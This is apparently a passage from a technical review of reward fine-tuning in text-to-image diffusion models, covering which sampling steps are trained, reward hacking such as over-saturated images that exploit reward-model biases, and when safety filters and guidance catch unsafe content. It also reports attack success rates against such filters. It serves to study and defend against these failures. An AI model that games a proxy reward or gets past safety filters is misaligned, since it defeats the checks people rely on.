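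The switch also changed the guidance. Sorokin's team used guidance with the original model but not with the tuned one, because each worked best that way. Guidance usually reduces variety, so it probably doesn't explain the increase in variety. But it could well explain why, on SDXL, the CLIP match to the prompt rose from 31.96 to 33.69 when the original model handled the first half of the run. Guidance alone can improve the match, so the rise doesn't show that the tuned weights had damaged the early composition.

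ReFL needed many tuned steps to produce attractive images. Sorokin's team put the minimum at 30 of 40 steps in one comparison and at about half the steps elsewhere. This is more than the 10 to 20 of 50 that Clark and colleagues found, but they were looking for a substantial change, which is a less demanding standard than high quality.

Sorokin and colleagues suggest that ReFL models need so many steps because the tuned network runs the entire sampling process during training. Its early steps already push the image towards a high score, so the network never has to learn to make large improvements in the late steps alone. Another possible reason is that the tuned network handles the original model's half-finished images less well because it is rarely given them in training.

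### Training the late steps to work alone

ImageReFL, the training method from the same paper, addresses both problems. It starts from a real photograph with noise added up to an intermediate level, rather than from pure noise. The tuned network then removes the noise, and the reward gradient passes back through only the final prediction. The network is therefore trained to improve images whose composition it did not create.

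Training on this reward alone caused severe overfitting, so Sorokin's team added the ordinary denoising loss and made every fourth update a standard ReFL update that starts from pure noise. They then used the tuned weights for only the last 10 of 40 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the last 5 on SDXL. Under the standard schedule, these final steps begin at noise levels of about 0.41 and 0.29, respectively.

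On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ImageReFL with 10 tuned steps scored about as high on ImageReward as ReFL with all 40 steps tuned, and its images were more varied. Late steps can evidently raise preference scores a lot when the model is trained for it. However, ImageReFL trained for 40 epochs and ReFL for 20, and ImageReFL also learned from real photographs, so the different starting point may not explain the whole result.

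In a study with 20 participants and 4,800 votes, human judges also found ImageReFL's images more varied than ReFL's 69% to 77% of the time across the four combinations of model and reward. They preferred ImageReFL on visual appeal 69% to 73% of the time in three of the combinations, and 46% of the time in the fourth, Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned to HPSv2.1.

Starting from noisy photographs does not confine the change to the late steps, because all steps share the same weights and a quarter of the updates run the tuned network from pure noise. The early steps are protected because the original weights handle them when the model generates an image. Sorokin's team tuned the main network directly, so this requires keeping two full copies of it, which a LoRA would avoid.

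### Blending the two models

Another way to protect the early steps is to change over gradually. Jena and colleagues run both models at every step and average their outputs:

$$v=\big(1-s^p\big)\,v_{\text{original}}+s^p\,v_{\text{tuned}},$$

where $s$ is the share of the run already completed and $p$ controls how late the tuned model takes over. With $p=2$, the tuned model contributes 6% after a quarter of the run, 25% halfway through and 56% after three quarters. They call the method annealed importance guidance (AIG).

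For models tuned to PickScore, AIG gave a better balance of reward and variety than scaling down the LoRA or penalising drift. Its advantage was smaller for models tuned to HPSv2. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred AIG to plain last-step tuning for both variety and quality.

But AIG barely improved how well images matched their prompts. Jena's team point out that it relies on a high-scoring image existing close to the one the original model has started. This is usually true when changing style, but may not be when correcting a count or spatial relation. If the original model has begun to draw three cats and the prompt specifies four, a tuned model that takes over late has little chance to add another.

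Sorokin's team compared AIG with their abrupt switch. On SDXL tuned to HPSv2.1, the two methods produced almost equally varied images. The abrupt switch scored higher on ImageReward (1.445 against 1.295), and AIG scored slightly higher on HPSv2.1.

Work on faster models also links variety to the first steps. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium trained to imitate the full model. Its images for the same prompt varied less than the full model's, with a variety score of 0.214 against 0.269. Replacing only the first step with the full model's sampling over the same interval raised the score to 0.312. That increase was 91% of the gain from replacing more steps. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise uses the original model for the first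 step or steps and the faster one for the rest.

Neither study involves a reward, but they support the idea behind combined generation because the unchanged later steps preserved the variety that the first step had restored.

### Separate weights for separate steps

A more thorough solution is to give different parts of the run their own trainable weights, so that gradients from late steps cannot change the weights used at early steps. Tang and colleagues did this for the first step of their four-step model by freezing the network and adding 72,192 trainable parameters that are active only in that step. Variety rose from 0.214 to 0.294, while PickScore fell by 0.7% and HPSv2.1 by 1.5%. *TimeStep Master* trains a separate LoRA for each range of noise levels, though for general fine-tuning rather than for a reward.

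Alibaba PAI's *Wan2.2-Fun-Reward-LoRAs* applies the idea to reward tuning in a video model. Wan2.2 has one network for high noise levels and another for low ones, and Alibaba PAI trained separate LoRAs for each network by backpropagating one of two preference rewards, HPSv2.1 or MPS. The low-noise LoRA for MPS learned much more slowly than the others, and Alibaba PAI recommends the HPSv2.1 version for that network.

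Separating the weights didn't prevent reward hacking. After enough training, the reward kept rising without the videos improving, partly because the model added artifacts to the background. The published examples use both LoRAs together, so they don't show what the low-noise LoRA changes by itself. Running it alone would isolate the effect of late-step tuning, since the early network would be unchanged.

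*HyperAlign* goes further and generates new LoRA weights during sampling. A second network produces them from the prompt, the noisy state and the noise level. Xie and colleagues compared three versions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with HPSv2 as the reward:

| When the LoRA weights change | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.2500 | 0.111 |
| Never; one set for the whole run | 0.2877 | 0.595 |
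| At 5% and 20% of the run | 0.2885 | 0.698 |
| At every step | 0.2957 | 0.773 |

A single set of weights produced most of the HPSv2 gain, so a reward method doesn't need stage-specific weights to raise this score. The further gain from changing the weights at every step may come partly from adapting them to each image as well as to the noise level. On FLUX.1-dev, the images from Xie's team kept more variety than those from *DanceGRPO* (LPIPS of 0.497 against 0.466). The team also trained on preferred images to limit reward hacking, which may explain some of the difference.

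### What this means for the earlier claims

The steps that supply gradients and the steps where the tuned weights act can be very different:

| Method | Reward gradient comes from | Tuned weights act in |
|---|---|---|
| DRaFT with $K=1$ | Last step | All steps |
| ReFL | One random late step | All steps |
| ReFL with combined generation | One random late step | Later part of the run |
| ImageReFL | One random late step | Last 5 or 10 of 40 steps |
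| AIG | Last step | All steps, with a growing share |
| Separate reward LoRAs for Wan2.2 | Each network's own range | Each network's own range |

AdaScope, a reinforcement learning method from Yan and colleagues, leaves some early and late steps out of training, but its updates still change the weights those steps use.

In ordinary reward tuning, training at late steps also changes how the model behaves at early steps. It can change only the late steps if the early steps have separate weights or use the original weights.

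Measurements on untuned models support a weaker form of the claim that late steps mostly fix texture, and the results from tuned models don't contradict it. Using a tuned LoRA for only the last two or five steps changed little, and AIG did little to correct composition. GenEval scores were better after last-step training, but the tuned weights ran from the first step and could have changed the composition there.

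It is still uncertain whether changes in the model's early behaviour caused the gain in images with both requested objects. One could test this by taking a model tuned through the last step alone, starting it from the same noises as before, and using the tuned weights only for the last few steps and the original weights for the rest. If the gain disappeared, the changed early behaviour would be responsible. If it remained, late steps could change more of an image's content than the prompt-switching and activation-editing experiments suggest.

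## Are the reward gains from late-step training superficial?

Some of the reward gains from late-step training are superficial, but training late is probably not the main cause. When late-step methods tune FLUX to one preference score, other preference scores usually rise too, and composition also improves in some studies. In one detailed human study, however, images were no better or were worse after late-step training, and the same was true after training across the whole run. Changing the reward improved that study's human ratings much more than changing which steps were trained.

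### Three tests

A gain is superficial if it appears only in the training reward. Researchers can check whether the gain also appears in other reward models' scores, in human judgements, and in benchmarks such as GenEval, which test whether the image contains what the prompt asked for.

The easiest test is to score the images with a reward model that wasn't used in training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this cross-reward generalization in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*. They tune a model to one reward and plot a second reward's score against the first. If the second score stalls or falls while the first keeps climbing, the model is over-optimised. This test can miss superficial gains because reward models resemble each other. PickScore and HPSv2, for example, are both built on CLIP, so the same flaw can raise both scores.

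Human judgement is more direct, but the studies vary a lot in quality. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, reports human preferences on 30 prompts from a single annotator, who also co-wrote the paper.

A gain can also pass the first two tests and fail the third, in which case people like the pictures more but the pictures don't match their prompts any better. The texture-only view of late steps predicts this kind of gain.

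Under the stricter definition in *GARDO* (2025), reward hacking occurs when a model maximises the proxy reward used in training but has a lower average true reward, the one the proxy stands for, than the untuned model. By that definition, a gain can be superficial without being hacking, because the images may be as good as they were before tuning.

### Which steps produce over-processed images?

To test the effect of timing, Shen and colleagues tuned three versions of FLUX.1-dev to the same reward, PickScore. They used Direct-Align, which can train at any noise level, and turned off its usual reduction in weight for late steps. One version trained on the noisiest 25% of noise levels, one on the cleanest 25%, and one on all of them.

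For each of 200 prompts, annotators then compared one image from each of the three versions. They looked for images that were too saturated, too smooth or lacking in detail, and marked the worst of the three as hacked. Training only on the cleanest noise levels significantly increased the hacking rate. The rate was still considerable for the version trained on all levels, including the late ones. Shen and colleagues think the late-trained version had overfitted to PickScore's preference for smooth images.

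These rates are only relative. If annotators always pick one image out of three, the rates add up to 100%, and three equally good models would each get about 33%, even if all three were bad. So the early-trained version may also have been over-processed, just less often the worst. The comparison leaves out the untuned model, and Shen's team don't describe matching the three versions by PickScore. A version tuned to a higher PickScore would probably look more processed, whichever steps were trained.

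The two 25% ranges also cover very different numbers of sampling steps. At FLUX's usual schedule shifts of 1.6 to 3.2, the cleanest quarter of the noise range covers the last 9% to 17% of steps, while the noisiest quarter covers the first 35% to 52%.

### Higher scores and lower ratings

Shen and colleagues also compared several methods on FLUX.1-dev, all with HPSv2.1 as the training reward. The last column gives the share of images that annotators rated excellent overall:

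| Method | Steps trained | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic | GenEval | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned FLUX | – | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 5.87 | 0.678 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | One late step | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 5.90 | 0.656 | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | Last step | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.178 | 5.73 | 0.636 | 4.7% |
| *DanceGRPO* | Across the run | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 6.02 | 0.585 | 3.7% |
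| Direct-Align | Across the run, with less weight on late steps | 0.294 | 23.03 | 1.223 | 6.03 | 0.668 | 3.9% |

ReFL raised all four reward scores, so it passes the test that uses other reward models. It fails the other two tests because fewer of its images were excellent and its GenEval score fell.

But the drops in the table aren't specific to late-step training. *DanceGRPO* trains steps from across the run, and its GenEval score fell more than four times as much as ReFL's. DRaFT-LV trains only the last step, and its human ratings were almost unchanged after tuning. The share rated excellent went from 8.2% to 8.3% for realism and from 9.8% to 9.7% for aesthetics. If training late steps were the main problem, DRaFT-LV should have had the worst ratings.

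Some of these differences are small enough that they may be due to chance. Five annotators rated each of 500 prompts, so ReFL fell from about 133 excellent ratings out of 2,500 to 78. Annotators tend to agree about the same image, so this result is less certain than it would be with 2,500 independent ratings. DRaFT-LV's drop of 0.6 points could easily be chance. On GenEval, with the standard four images per prompt, chance could produce a difference of about 2 points, so ReFL's drop is borderline, while *DanceGRPO*'s is clearly real.

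The share of images rated excellent is also a narrow measure. An image gets that rating overall only if it is excellent on every criterion, including its match to the prompt, so the share doesn't reflect improvements from poor to acceptable. Under the rating guide, annotators mark down oily surfaces, over-saturated colours, bright edges and plain textures. These are known side effects of preference tuning, so the ratings should detect them well, but people without the guide might mind them less.

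### Gains that carry over

Liang and colleagues found much better transfer when they tuned FLUX.1-dev to HPSv2.1 on general prompts. UnifiedReward is a multimodal model that gives separate scores for prompt match and image quality, and the last column shows its score for prompt match:

| Method | PickScore | ImageReward | UnifiedReward, prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned FLUX | 22.79 | 1.046 | 3.451 |
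| ReFL | 23.63 | 1.347 | 3.479 |
| DRaFT-LV | 23.64 | 1.338 | 3.487 |
| LeapAlign | 23.71 | 1.510 | 3.498 |

ReFL also raised HPSv3 from 13.50 to 15.51, while LeapAlign reached 15.77. The two late-step methods achieved over 90% of LeapAlign's gain in PickScore, but only 58% to 75% of its gains in ImageReward and prompt match. This might mean that training early steps mostly helps images follow the prompt. However, DRTune also trains early steps, and it did not consistently beat ReFL on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It scored 1.432 on ImageReward against ReFL's 1.424, and 23.47 on PickScore against ReFL's 23.50.

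Liang and colleagues had no human raters, so they don't contradict Shen and colleagues about how the images look to people, but the two teams disagree about composition. In Liang's experiments, ReFL and DRaFT-LV raised GenEval scores after training on GenEval-style prompts. Those prompts can't fully explain the gains, because *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* also reports gains in a comparison that used general prompts.

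Overtraining alone does not explain why composition got worse in Shen's team's experiments. Their ReFL raised HPSv2.1 by only 0.009, while Liang's raised it by 0.077. The test prompts differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but only the tuning with the smaller gain hurt composition. Each team also used its own versions of the late-step methods, so it is still unclear whether late-step tuning to a preference score usually helps or harms composition.

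Tuning a model to a preference score can improve composition. Passaro and colleagues tested models tuned with SERF, which trains across the noise range, by generating 16 images for each of 200 GenEval prompts. The untuned model passed 63.3% of the time, compared with 67.4% for the version tuned to HPSv2.1 and 69.0% for the version tuned to PickScore. Each tuned result is an average over three training runs. Neither reward directly measures whether the objects or their positions are correct.

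### What reward models get wrong

According to Shen and colleagues, HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish images, PickScore to purple ones and ImageReward to overexposed ones. They also cite earlier work in which reward models gave higher scores to smooth images with little detail. Late steps can still change colour and texture, so late-step training gives a model an easy way to exploit these biases. But a model trained at every step can exploit them too. For instance, *DanceGRPO*'s images often had a glossy finish and bright edges.

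Reward models also miss damage that a person would notice at once. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible faults for the same prompt. This comes close to a benchmark for reward hacking, although it tests the reward models and not the generators tuned to them. The table shows how often each model scored the clean image higher, with ties counting as half:

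| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | 42% |
| HPS | 53% |
| UnifiedReward | 65% |
| ImageReward | 68% |
| ArtifactReward (Hong and colleagues) | 80% |

Guessing on 202 pairs would usually be right 43% to 57% of the time, so HPS did no better than guessing, and the aesthetic score did slightly worse. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", the clean image scored 0.227 on HPS and the faulty one 0.290. Tuning a generator to such a score provides little training signal against deformed objects, whichever steps are trained.

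ArtifactReward uses a multimodal model to judge whether the picture contains unrealistic faults. Hong and colleagues used about 200 example images to optimise the wording of the question given to the model. Those images may overlap with the test pairs, so the 80% figure could be too high.

Rewards for content have the opposite weakness, since training on them can raise the content score while making the finish worse. When Hong and colleagues used an object detector as the reward, the detector's score rose, but preference and aesthetic scores fell and some objects appeared twice or in pieces. *GARDO* reports that image quality also fell with *Flow-GRPO* when the reward measured how well the image rendered text.

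### Is the timing of the reward to blame?

Zhang and colleagues (2024) trace reward hacking to the way training spreads one final score over many sampling steps. Their method, TDPO, adds a small network called a critic, which estimates a separate reward for each step, and updates the image model one step at a time. When they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with TDPO, scores on other reward models held up better than with DDPO or AlignProp. With all models at an aesthetic score of about 7, TDPO's example images also matched prompts such as "Four wolves in the park" better.

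In the same experiments, however, updating DDPO's weights 100 times per round of images instead of twice made training faster but over-optimisation worse. Regularly resetting every critic neuron that showed any activity reduced over-optimisation. Neither change alters which sampling steps the method trains, so TDPO's advantage may not come from its step-by-step rewards.

In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan and colleagues go further and call the uniform reward the root cause of reward hacking. They argue that repeating one reward over consecutive steps teaches the model shortcuts, which appear as repeated structures, exaggerated local patterns or a loss of variety.

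Hong and colleagues tuned Janus-Pro to HPS, and it still produced over-saturated pictures with deformed objects. Janus-Pro builds an image one token at a time and has no denoising steps, so this result is a problem for any explanation based only on those steps.

Their results also depended on how good the model was before tuning. On a benchmark scored by GPT-4o, tuning the smaller Janus-Pro to HPS raised its realism from 0.355 to 0.452 and its consistency with the prompt from 0.242 to 0.296. The larger Janus-Pro's images became more attractive but less realistic (0.547 to 0.475) and slightly less consistent with the prompt (0.434 to 0.416). Xue and colleagues similarly found that tuning to HPSv2.1 improved composition in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but damaged it in FLUX. Tuning may fix real faults in a weak model, but when a model has fewer faults to fix, the easiest way to raise the reward may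 be to exploit the reward's own errors.

### Cancelling the bias with a second prompt

SRPO (semantic relative preference optimization) is Shen and colleagues' attempt to correct the reward itself. A CLIP-style reward is roughly the dot product of an image vector $f(x)$ and a text vector $C$. SRPO scores the same image under two versions of its prompt, one with a word for the wanted quality and one with a word for its opposite, and subtracts:

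$$r(x)=f(x)\cdot C_{\text{wanted}}-f(x)\cdot C_{\text{unwanted}}.$$

Suppose an image scores 0.32 with "Realistic photo" in front of the prompt and 0.28 with "CG Render", and that a red tint adds 0.02 to both scores. The difference is 0.04 with or without the tint, so making the image redder no longer raises the reward. The subtraction would not remove a bias tied to only one of the added phrases, for example if the reward model links "Realistic photo" with warm colours.

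Most of the reward for matching the rest of the prompt should cancel as well, since both versions contain it. The results fit this. After tuning with SRPO, HPSv2.1 stayed at 0.289, ImageReward went from 1.115 to 1.118, and GenEval fell from 0.678 to 0.665. Two other scores did rise, PickScore from 22.67 to 23.04 and the aesthetic score from 5.87 to 6.19, and both were the highest in the comparison. Annotators rated 29.4% of the images excellent overall, compared with 5.3% for untuned FLUX, and the share rated excellent for realism rose from 8.2% to 38.9%. The pictures looked much better, but there was no sign that their composition improved.

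These figures allow a rough comparison between changing the steps and changing the reward:

| Comparison | Main change | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL to Direct-Align | Steps trained | 3.1% to 3.9% |
| Direct-Align to SRPO | Reward | 3.9% to 29.4% |

Neither comparison isolates a single change. Direct-Align also scores a nearly finished image, where ReFL scores a one-step prediction. SRPO applies its reward and its penalty at different noise levels, though Shen and colleagues got competitive results when they subtracted one from the other. The rating guide also has raters mark down the same artificial look that a contrast between photographs and computer graphics discourages, so the gain is probably larger than it would be under a more general question.

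Timing still matters with the corrected reward. When Shen's team removed the early-step training or the lower weight on late steps, the images became less realistic and more saturated. The simplest explanation is that late-step training makes a model more likely to learn the reward's faults, and correcting the reward leaves fewer to learn.

### Keeping the steps and changing the reward

A cleaner test of the reward comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*. They tuned FLUX.1-dev with *Flow-GRPO*, which trains across the run, and varied only the reward:

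| Reward | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval | Counting | Attribute binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 22.42 | 1.27 | 62.92 | 71.56 | 42.25 |
| HPSv2 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 59.31 | 62.81 | 34.75 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 22.61 | 1.30 | 64.85 | 71.81 | 40.75 |
| UnifiedReward | 22.88 | 1.38 | 67.28 | 72.25 | 49.50 |
| Pairwise win rate | 23.02 | 1.44 | 70.53 | 74.06 | 57.25 |

Training with HPSv2 raised the two preference scores not used in training but lowered the counting score by almost nine points. On T2I-CompBench, another test of composition, the score for spatial relations in the image plane fell from 28.0 to 22.1. Checking only other reward models would not have revealed these declines. After about 160 updates, the images became severely over-saturated while the HPSv2 score kept rising. Training with UnifiedReward improved composition, but the images drifted towards an unnaturally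 dark style.

The last row uses a different kind of reward, in which a multimodal model compares every pair of images in a group and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Wang and colleagues argue that this avoids an "illusory advantage" that arises because *Flow-GRPO* divides by the spread of scores in the group. Scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.301 and 0.302 produce the same advantages as 20, 21, 21 and 22, so training can end up optimizing for meaningless differences.

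Converting UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates separates this effect from the quality of the judge. The conversion made the dark drift much weaker and raised GenEval slightly, from 67.28 to 68.13, so the form of the reward matters even when the judge and the steps stay the same. The paper's explanation is less certain, because win rates also magnify tiny differences. An image that leads by 0.001 still wins its comparison outright. Win rates may help mainly by limiting how much an image can gain from one extreme score.

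Human raters have also preferred a model with a lower preference score. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) compares images that models tuned to different rewards generate from the same starting noise. Tuning a model to HPSv2.1 raised its HPSv2.1 score from 29.8 to 31.1 and its PickScore from 22.5 to 22.8. Yet raters chose the image from a model tuned to another reward, Swap-Pair, in 58.1% of 1,500 overall judgements (plausible range 54.6% to 61.6%) and in 59.7% of judgements about prompt match. Both models were tuned, so this comparison doesn't show that the HPSv2.1 version was worse than the original.

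Even a good reward can stop helping if the model is optimized too strongly for it. Liang and colleagues normally stop rewarding an image once its HPSv2.1 score passes 0.55. When they raised this threshold to 0.95 and still trained steps from across the run, ImageReward fell from 1.510 to 1.389, and HPSv2.1 itself fell slightly.

Other recent work also focuses on the reward. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reduces reward hacking by using gradients from a reward model made less sensitive to small changes in the image and in its own weights. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines a preference reward with a score for requested content, a penalty for unwanted additions and a separate penalty for known forms of hacking. One of its preference models was trained on about 5 million pairs of votes on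 images from more than 100 generators. The researchers randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of these images during training to make the model less sensitive to such surface features.

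## When is unsafe content decided during sampling?

Safety filters that check unfinished images catch most unsafe content only in the last part of sampling, partly because those images are still noisy. The content may become unavoidable at a different point. One system averted most hateful images by going back to the middle of sampling, and another paints over nudity and violence in the last two steps. For small symbols and recognisable faces, the timing is only inferred from their size. All of these findings are for models that have not been preference-tuned.

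### Spotting unsafe content in an unfinished picture

Hateful images are hard to detect because the parts can be harmless on their own. A stereotype may consist of an ordinary member of some group next to an ordinary weapon. Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *TIDIER*, built a safety system around a database of 49 such concepts, each paired with a neutral counterpart. At a chosen step, the system decodes the unfinished latent into a picture and converts the picture into a vector $v$. It then compares $v$ with stored vectors for harmful concepts, $\mu_c$, and harmless contexts, $\nu_s$:

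$$m=\max_c\, v\cdot\mu_c-\max_s\, v\cdot\nu_s$$

A high margin $m$ means the picture resembles a harmful concept more than any harmless one. In practice, the harmful score also includes evidence from the prompt. The system intervenes if the margin or the harmful score exceeds a threshold.

The researchers moved this check to different points of a 50-step run on SDXL. The noise levels below are calculated from the model's standard schedule and converted to the straight path:

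| Check after step | Noise level, about | Harmful images detected | Harmful images repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.36 | 69% | 49% |
| 42 | 0.32 | 80% | 64% |
| 44 | 0.28 | 88% | 76% |
| 46 | 0.23 | 93% | 79% |
| 48 | 0.16 | 95% | 74% |

Kaippilly Mana and colleagues conclude that harmful meaning emerges late in sampling, but a simpler explanation is that their detector misses it earlier. Their system decodes the noisy state rather than the one-step prediction, and that state is still more than a third noise after step 40. The detection threshold is also the same at every step, so if noise lowers all the scores, few harmful images will pass it, even if they already score higher than harmless ones. The team also reports that harmful and harmless runs are hard to tell apart early on, but decoding noisy states could cause that too.

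Other work suggests that much of the information is available sooner. Fan and colleagues could judge counts and positions after a fifth of the run, and Yamamoto and colleagues could read much of the layout from the network's activations about as early. Neither team tested unsafe content, but a violent scene also consists of objects and positions. *Wukong* (2025) detects unsafe content from the network's intermediate outputs at early steps instead of from a decoded picture. The fairest comparison would run detectors of both kinds, those that use intermediate outputs and those that use decoded pictures, on the same images at the same steps.

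Late checks also suit a system that repairs images. In *GuardPaint*, Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 82,000 images with prompts, labelled safe, nudity or violence. It correctly classified 88% of held-out images from the same collection, catching 78% of the nudity and 89% of the violence. These overall figures don't show how accuracy changes from step to step.

Dhoot and colleagues say that coherent structure typically appears after 70% to 80% of the run, and that noise dominates the decoded pictures before then. They also decode the noisy state, so this range describes when the pictures become clear enough for their detector to use. They recommend checking only the last two steps. Checking up to eight steps let fewer attacks through, but each extra check helped less than the one before. On FLUX.1-dev, a single late check gave most of the benefit.

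### Averting it once the run has started

If TIDIER detects a harmful concept in its check after step 46, it rewinds to step 18, where the noise level is about 0.72. It then resumes sampling with a prompt that contains the concept's neutral counterpart. A rewind raises the total from 50 steps to 78, and the worst case takes 1.74 times as long as ordinary sampling.

Changing the prompt at step 18 was often not enough. It repaired 41% of the images from explicitly hateful prompts and 24% of those whose prompts only implied a stereotype. The system did much better when it also blended in a little of a harmless reference image, with noise added to match:

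$$\hat z=(1-M)\,z+M\,\big[(1-\lambda)\,z+\lambda\,z_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

Here $z$ is the noisy state, $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference image at the same noise level, and $M$ marks the region that the network associates with the harmful concept. With $\lambda=0.1$, the reference makes up only a tenth of the state even where $M=1$, yet the repair rates rose to 84% and 73%.

A prompt can lose much of its influence before the image becomes hard to change, so a failed prompt switch doesn't prove that content is fixed. Switching the prompt 36% of the way through the run averted about a third of the harmful images, while switching it and nudging the state slightly averted about four fifths.

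The team also varied how far back the system goes:

| Rewind to step | Share of run completed | Harmful images repaired | Change to the picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 62% | 0.37 |
| 14 | 28% | 73% | 0.30 |
| 18 | 36% | 79% | 0.25 |
| 22 | 44% | 80% | 0.28 |
| 26 | 52% | 74% | 0.34 |

Rewinding to step 10 worked worst, though it should have worked best if harmful content simply became harder to change as sampling went on. This may be because the reference image has only a weak effect, which the network can override in the 40 steps that remain. Rewinding to step 26 still repaired 74% of cases, so the content could usually be repaired even halfway through the run. It also changed the picture more than rewinding to step 18 did, and the reason for this is less clear, since it redoes fewer steps.

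The repair rates are less convincing than they look because they depend on TIDIER's own harm score. Adding the rewind to a version that already rewrites the prompt cut the average harm score on harmful prompts from 0.55 to 0.24. But toxicity as measured by LlavaGuard, a separate classifier, fell only from 0.29 to 0.27 for explicit prompts and from 0.285 to 0.255 for implied ones. Some of the repaired images may therefore have moved away from the stored vectors without becoming much safer.

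GuardPaint can change the picture much later because it doesn't need the original network to redraw it. When the detector flags a region, a separate model trained to fill in missing parts of pictures generates five replacements. GuardPaint picks the best one that still fits the prompt and blends it into the latent. This lets it paint clothes on a naked figure after the original model has almost finished.

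On Stable Diffusion 1.5, GuardPaint reduced the success rate of one attack, which uses a language model to disguise unsafe requests, from 8.25% to 1.94%. On FLUX.1-dev, the success rate of another attack fell less, from 8.25% to 6.99%. The figures without GuardPaint come from an existing benchmark, not the team's own runs, so small differences may partly reflect the set-up.

Early repairs were less reliable on flow-matching models such as FLUX. In some failures, the original model still had the unsafe prompt and enough remaining steps to partly undo the replacement, which left a blurred or incoherent patch. This is less likely after a late repair, because the original model can no longer make large changes by then.

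How late in sampling unsafe content can still be prevented therefore depends on the method. Changing the prompt stops working fairly early, adjusting the noisy state works for longer, and painting over the content works almost to the end. None of these experiments changed the network's weights, which is what reward tuning does.

### Safety guidance with a delayed start

An older method steers every image away from unsafe concepts without checking it first. Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski, Brack and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a third prediction to ordinary guidance, based on a text $s$ that lists unsafe concepts. In simplified form:

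$$v=v_\varnothing+\gamma\,\big[(v_c-v_\varnothing)-\mu\,(v_s-v_\varnothing)\big]$$

The term with $\mu$ pushes the image away from the listed concepts. It is zero wherever the prompt already leads far enough away from them. It is also zero for a set number of initial steps, so that the original prompt can establish the composition.

A longer delay keeps the result closer to the image the user would otherwise have got, but it gives unsafe content more steps to form. The method's four presets wait 15, 10, 7 and 0 steps, from weakest to strongest. They also differ in how strongly they steer the image, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the delay.

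Even the longest delay ends after only 30% of the steps in a 50-step run, at a noise level of about 0.77. Tinaz and colleagues could still move objects during the first 40% of the run, so only the coarsest features are settled before the guidance starts. The guidance therefore acts for most of the period in which objects and clothing can still change.

Kaippilly Mana and colleagues used the 10-step preset as a comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where it lowered toxicity from 0.28 to 0.17. On SDXL, Safe Latent Diffusion did not lower toxicity (0.31 to 0.32). A test of the delay would hold the strength constant and change only the starting step.

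### What does "later" mean in SafeDIG?

*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety steering works better "at later diffusion timesteps". This probably isn't evidence that intervening late in the run is better.

SafeDIG uses sparse autoencoders to find patterns linked to harmful content in the network's activations. During sampling, it pushes the activations towards a safer pattern or away from a harmful one. On FLUX.1-dev, this lowered the share of unsafe images from 24.7% to 11.5% across seven kinds of harmful prompt.

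The claim about timing comes from a small set of example images, apparently for a single prompt, "zombie apocalypse, 1900's photo." Xue and colleagues add that images often become safer at later timesteps even without steering, so "later" can hardly refer to when steering begins. They also describe their safest setting as "Repel 0.6 + 50 steps", which gives the steering strength and the length of the run. The most natural reading is that they compared runs with different total numbers of steps.

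On that reading, the examples suggest that longer runs produce safer images, with or without steering. The examples don't compare early and late intervention, and the researchers list timesteps among the things their study doesn't resolve.

SafeDIG's results on "late-trunk" steering are easy to misread in the same way, because the trunk is the network's stack of layers, and every sampling step passes through all of it. SafeDIG found steering more reliable in the middle layers than in the last ones, but this doesn't show which sampling steps to choose.

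### Fewer steps, slightly more unsafe images

Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, tested the effect of run length with many more prompts. They gave the same models 1,000 prompts for sexually explicit images and compared the usual number of steps with 16. NudeNet is a detector for exposed body parts, and the safety checker is a CLIP-based filter that came with early versions of Stable Diffusion:

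| Model and detector | Usual number of steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, NudeNet | 24.3% (28 steps) | 24.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, safety checker | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| FLUX.1-dev, NudeNet | 25.6% (50 steps) | 28.1% |
| FLUX.1-dev, safety checker | 61.1% | 61.2% |

All four rates rose, though three of the changes are small. For violence, the unsafe rate rose from 62.3% to 64.2% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and from 54.6% to 55.5% on FLUX. The results appear to cover five images per prompt. If the images were independent, chance could produce a difference of about 1.7 points between two NudeNet rates, so FLUX's NudeNet rise of 2.5 points is probably real, but the rise on Stable Diffusion 3.5 could be noise.

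Ziv and Sharif also measured the percentage of prompts that gave at least one unsafe image in five tries. This percentage mostly rose with fewer steps too, but it fell in three cases, including violence on FLUX (76.9% to 76.4%). Using fewer steps therefore produced more unsafe images on average, but not in every case.

In another test, they generated 200 images from one suggestive prompt at each number of steps, using the same starting noises each time. On FLUX.1-dev, the images' average CLIP similarity to the word "nudity" rose from 0.239 with 50 steps to 0.261 with 8.

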